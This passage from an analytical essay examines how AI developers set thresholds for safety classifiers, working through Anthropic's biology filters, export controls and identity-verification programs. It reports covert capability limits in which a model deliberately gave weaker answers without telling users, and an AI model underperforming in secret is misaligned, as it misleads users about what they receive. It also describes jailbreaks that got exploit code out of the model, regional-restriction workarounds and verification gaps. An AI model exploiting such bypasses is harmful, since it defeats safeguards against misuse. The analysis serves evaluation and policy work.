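Anthropic said at launch that the filters were stricter than ideal and would frustrate some users. It later said that waiting for better biology safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic was therefore weighing three options: a wide filter, a narrower one, and a delay. Starting strict also helps with measurement, because users complain about being blocked but attackers don't report getting through.

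Anthropic did apologize for a different restriction, under which the model gave deliberately weaker answers to some requests about developing advanced AI without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry, Anthropic said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and made the restriction visible. It added that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers, and that it was working to reduce them quickly. Hidden restrictions also make validation harder, because users can't report a mistake they don't know about.

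On June 12, the US government applied export controls to both models, barring foreign nationals from using them. According to CyberScoop, Amazon and another researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 within days, and officials feared that foreign adversaries could do the same. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

The Amazon researchers had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. According to Anthropic, many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, blocking this technique would prevent little harm, and C2 would be small. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and acknowledged that the classifier would also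 flag more benign requests during routine coding and debugging.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. The reported bypass had kept it off the market for almost three weeks. A developer who expects such consequences has a reason to set a lower threshold than the risk of misuse alone would justify. Anyone reviewing that threshold should ask which losses C2 includes, because a filter's benefits can outweigh its false alarms for the company but not for users.

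On August 7, Anthropic announced a narrower biology filter. Its staff had rewritten the rules that define what the classifier should block, consulted experts, updated the training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Educational and everyday health questions were much less likely to trigger a fallback, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered them. By then, flagged biology requests went to the newer Claude Opus 5.

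### What the 85% counts

The 85% is a drop in the number of fallbacks, not in mistakes about anyone's intent. Suppose the old filter caused 1,000 fallbacks, 10 of them for malicious senders, and the new one causes 150:

| | Benign fallbacks before | Benign fallbacks after | Drop in false alarms | Attackers missed who were caught before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new filter still catches all 10 | 990 | 140 | 86% | 0 |
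| The new filter catches none of them | 990 | 150 | 85% | 10 |

The drop in false alarms is almost the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the new filter is good at catching attackers. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research content. That is some reassurance about dangerous content, but it doesn't measure what share of malicious people the classifier catches.

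Part of the drop also comes from a change in what the filter is supposed to do. Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology when it launched Fable 5, then decided to allow more of it. If requests are labeled according to Anthropic's policy, some of the old fallbacks were correct at the time but would be errors now. A developer could separate the effect of the policy change from that of the classifier change by scoring both versions of the classifier against both versions of the policy.

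Anthropic described these changes differently with the next version of the model. *Made with Fable 5.1* says the new biology safeguards fire 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine, whereas the August announcement applied the 85% to all biology-related fallbacks. The two reductions may well be close, since most people asking about biology are harmless, but they have different denominators.

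The same announcement says that the new cybersecurity safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives" and that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. These claims aren't equivalent, because interventions include correct blocks. Anthropic had also started letting Fable find software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. That change would reduce interventions even if the classifier were no more accurate.

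### Replacing guesses about intent with evidence

Developers can also reduce false alarms by verifying users. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a program that bases access on a user's identity and trust as well as on the request.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how a model's response can depend on user verification. Its example is a request to write a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used web framework. By default, the model refuses or a filter flags the chat. For a verified defender, the same model writes the exploit but declines to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for users with stronger verification, also runs the exploit.

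Verification works by changing the prior probability, meaning the chance that a sender is malicious before anyone considers the request's wording. Suppose 10,000 people ask for an exploit and 100 of them are malicious. If 40% of the benign senders and 1% of the malicious ones have verified accounts, the groups look like this:

| | Malicious | Benign | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 1 | 3,960 | 0.025% |
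| Unverified | 99 | 5,940 | 1.6% |

The verified group's malicious share is about 0.025%, down from the original 1% but still above the 0.01% threshold for a fallback. Verified access therefore makes sense here only if the costs differ too. A fallback may cost a professional ten times as much as a casual user, because it interrupts paid work. With a C1 of 10, the threshold rises to about 0.1%, so the developer should let verified users through. C2 may also be lower for them, since an attacker whose identity is known is easier to trace and has more to lose.

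The weak point in this calculation is the 1%, because nobody knows what share of real attackers would pass verification. A developer could hire testers to apply with false documents, but would learn only how often those testers succeed.

### What the programs check

For its Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic checks individuals' government photo IDs and may ask for a live selfie. Organizations provide their legal name, address and registration number. To get Defense Access, the lowest tier, applicants need only pass this identity check, describe their security work and meet the account security rules. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

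Red Team Access requires evidence of professional work. A penetration testing company can use a recognized testing accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller company without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services, and a recent client reference or redacted work document. Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently, and says a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized Access, the highest tier.

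Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI now calls Daybreak Access, puts more emphasis on account security for individuals. They must pass an identity check, have a paid plan and use a physical security key that can't be copied to another device. A passkey saved on a phone doesn't count. Organizations go through a separate process.

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for research and development, while the model's other safeguards stay on. Anthropic developed the program with the US government and has enrolled its first participants. OpenAI asks applicants to its own biology program for a verifiable identity, an affiliation, authority to apply on their organization's behalf, and information about the proposed use.

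These checks are probably more useful against criminals than against government weapons programs, whose scientists can have real degrees and employers. Most researchers in the Soviet program Biopreparat would have had both. An earlier version of Anthropic's cybersecurity program page partly addresses this problem by saying the company also considers an organization's legal environment, its customers, and the risk that someone could compel the organization to share access.

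### What verification leaves open

Several requirements address known ways around an identity check, but none closes the gap completely:

| Gap | What developers require | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen accounts | Stronger logins; for some users, hardware keys or frequent replacement of access keys | A thief controls a computer on which the user is already logged in |
| Insiders | For Anthropic's higher tiers, background checks and limits on the number of users | An approved tester sells what they find |
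| Access passed to others | Separate approval from Anthropic for serving customers | A company hides its customers or lies about how it uses the model |
| People without credentials | A lower tier for individuals | A legitimate researcher can't prove who they are or lives in an unsupported region |

Organizations mostly attest to their own security controls, so the developer relies on their honesty. On Anthropic's Team plans, Defense Access also applies to every user in the organization, including people whose purpose nobody has checked.

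Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes a researcher in an unsupported region who reached Claude through US-based servers and an automatically generated account. Other requests came through a platform that served many life scientists, so checking the platform's identity would not have revealed which scientist sent a request. Anthropic's cybersecurity program limits this risk by currently refusing to approve products that let customers prompt the model themselves. An approved company can instead have its own staff run the model and give customers only the finished work.

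Verification can leave people without credentials worse off. In the example of 10,000 senders, 1.6% of the unverified group is malicious, compared with 1% of all senders. A developer who updates the threshold decision correctly therefore has more reason to block unverified senders, even though the senders themselves haven't changed. Independent researchers can apply only for the lowest tier of Anthropic's program, and OpenAI rejects applicants whose identity check shows they are under 18. Because these restrictions don't depend on intent, being unverified is weak evidence of malice, and a developer shouldn't record it as a malicious label.

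Verification can also go wrong on the developer's side. OpenAI found a technical issue in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual accounts and asked their owners to apply again. A validator who had counted all verified users as benign would have to recheck those accounts.

### Appeals as a remedy

Appeals affect where the threshold should be because they can undo a wrong decision. Suppose a wrongful suspension does a user 10 units of harm per day. If it lasts 20 days, C1 is 200 and the threshold is 2%. If a reviewer reverses it after two days, C1 is 20 and the threshold falls to 0.2%. A developer with a fast and accurate appeals process can therefore reasonably act on weaker evidence. This doesn't work for police reports, since a later correction can't undo a raid or an arrest.

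Anthropic lets applicants rejected from its cybersecurity program reapply after seven days and recommends doing so when they have stronger evidence. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Keeping the reasons secret makes forgery harder, but it may leave honest applicants unsure what to correct.

The message in OpenAI's React example suggests rephrasing a single blocked request. Rephrasing is quick for the user, but a successful second attempt doesn't show that the first block was wrong, because attackers can rephrase requests too.

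Inviting a random sample of blocked users to document their authorization gives a developer better evidence about the error rate than ordinary appeals do. Suppose 300 of 500 invited users provide documents that reviewers can verify. Apart from sampling error, between 60% and 100% of blocked users were then authorized, since any of the other 200 may be authorized but unwilling to reply.

### What retained data and verified users add

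Reviewers can use stored traffic to investigate complaints and look for attacks that the filter missed. Anthropic says it uses data kept from Fable and Mythos models to find new attacks and identify false positives. It normally deletes this data after 30 days, but can keep conversations longer if its automated systems flagged them or the law requires it.

This exception could easily bias a later validation. After 30 days, the stored conversations would be mostly flagged ones, so even a careful review of them would find few misses. If police trace an attack to an account three months later, the unflagged conversations that led to it may be gone. A developer should therefore draw a random sample of all traffic and have reviewers label it before the deletion date. The developer can keep the labels, scores and sampling weights after deleting the conversations if the privacy rules allow it.

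Verified users can also help measure false positives. A developer can run the public filter on these users' traffic without blocking anything. If the filter would flag 30% of their requests and at most 1 in 1,000 is malicious, its false positive rate for this group is between 29.9% and 30.1%. Like the student defense competition, this doesn't measure how many attackers the filter would catch. The result also applies only to people who apply and pass the checks, but their requests are current and come from real work.
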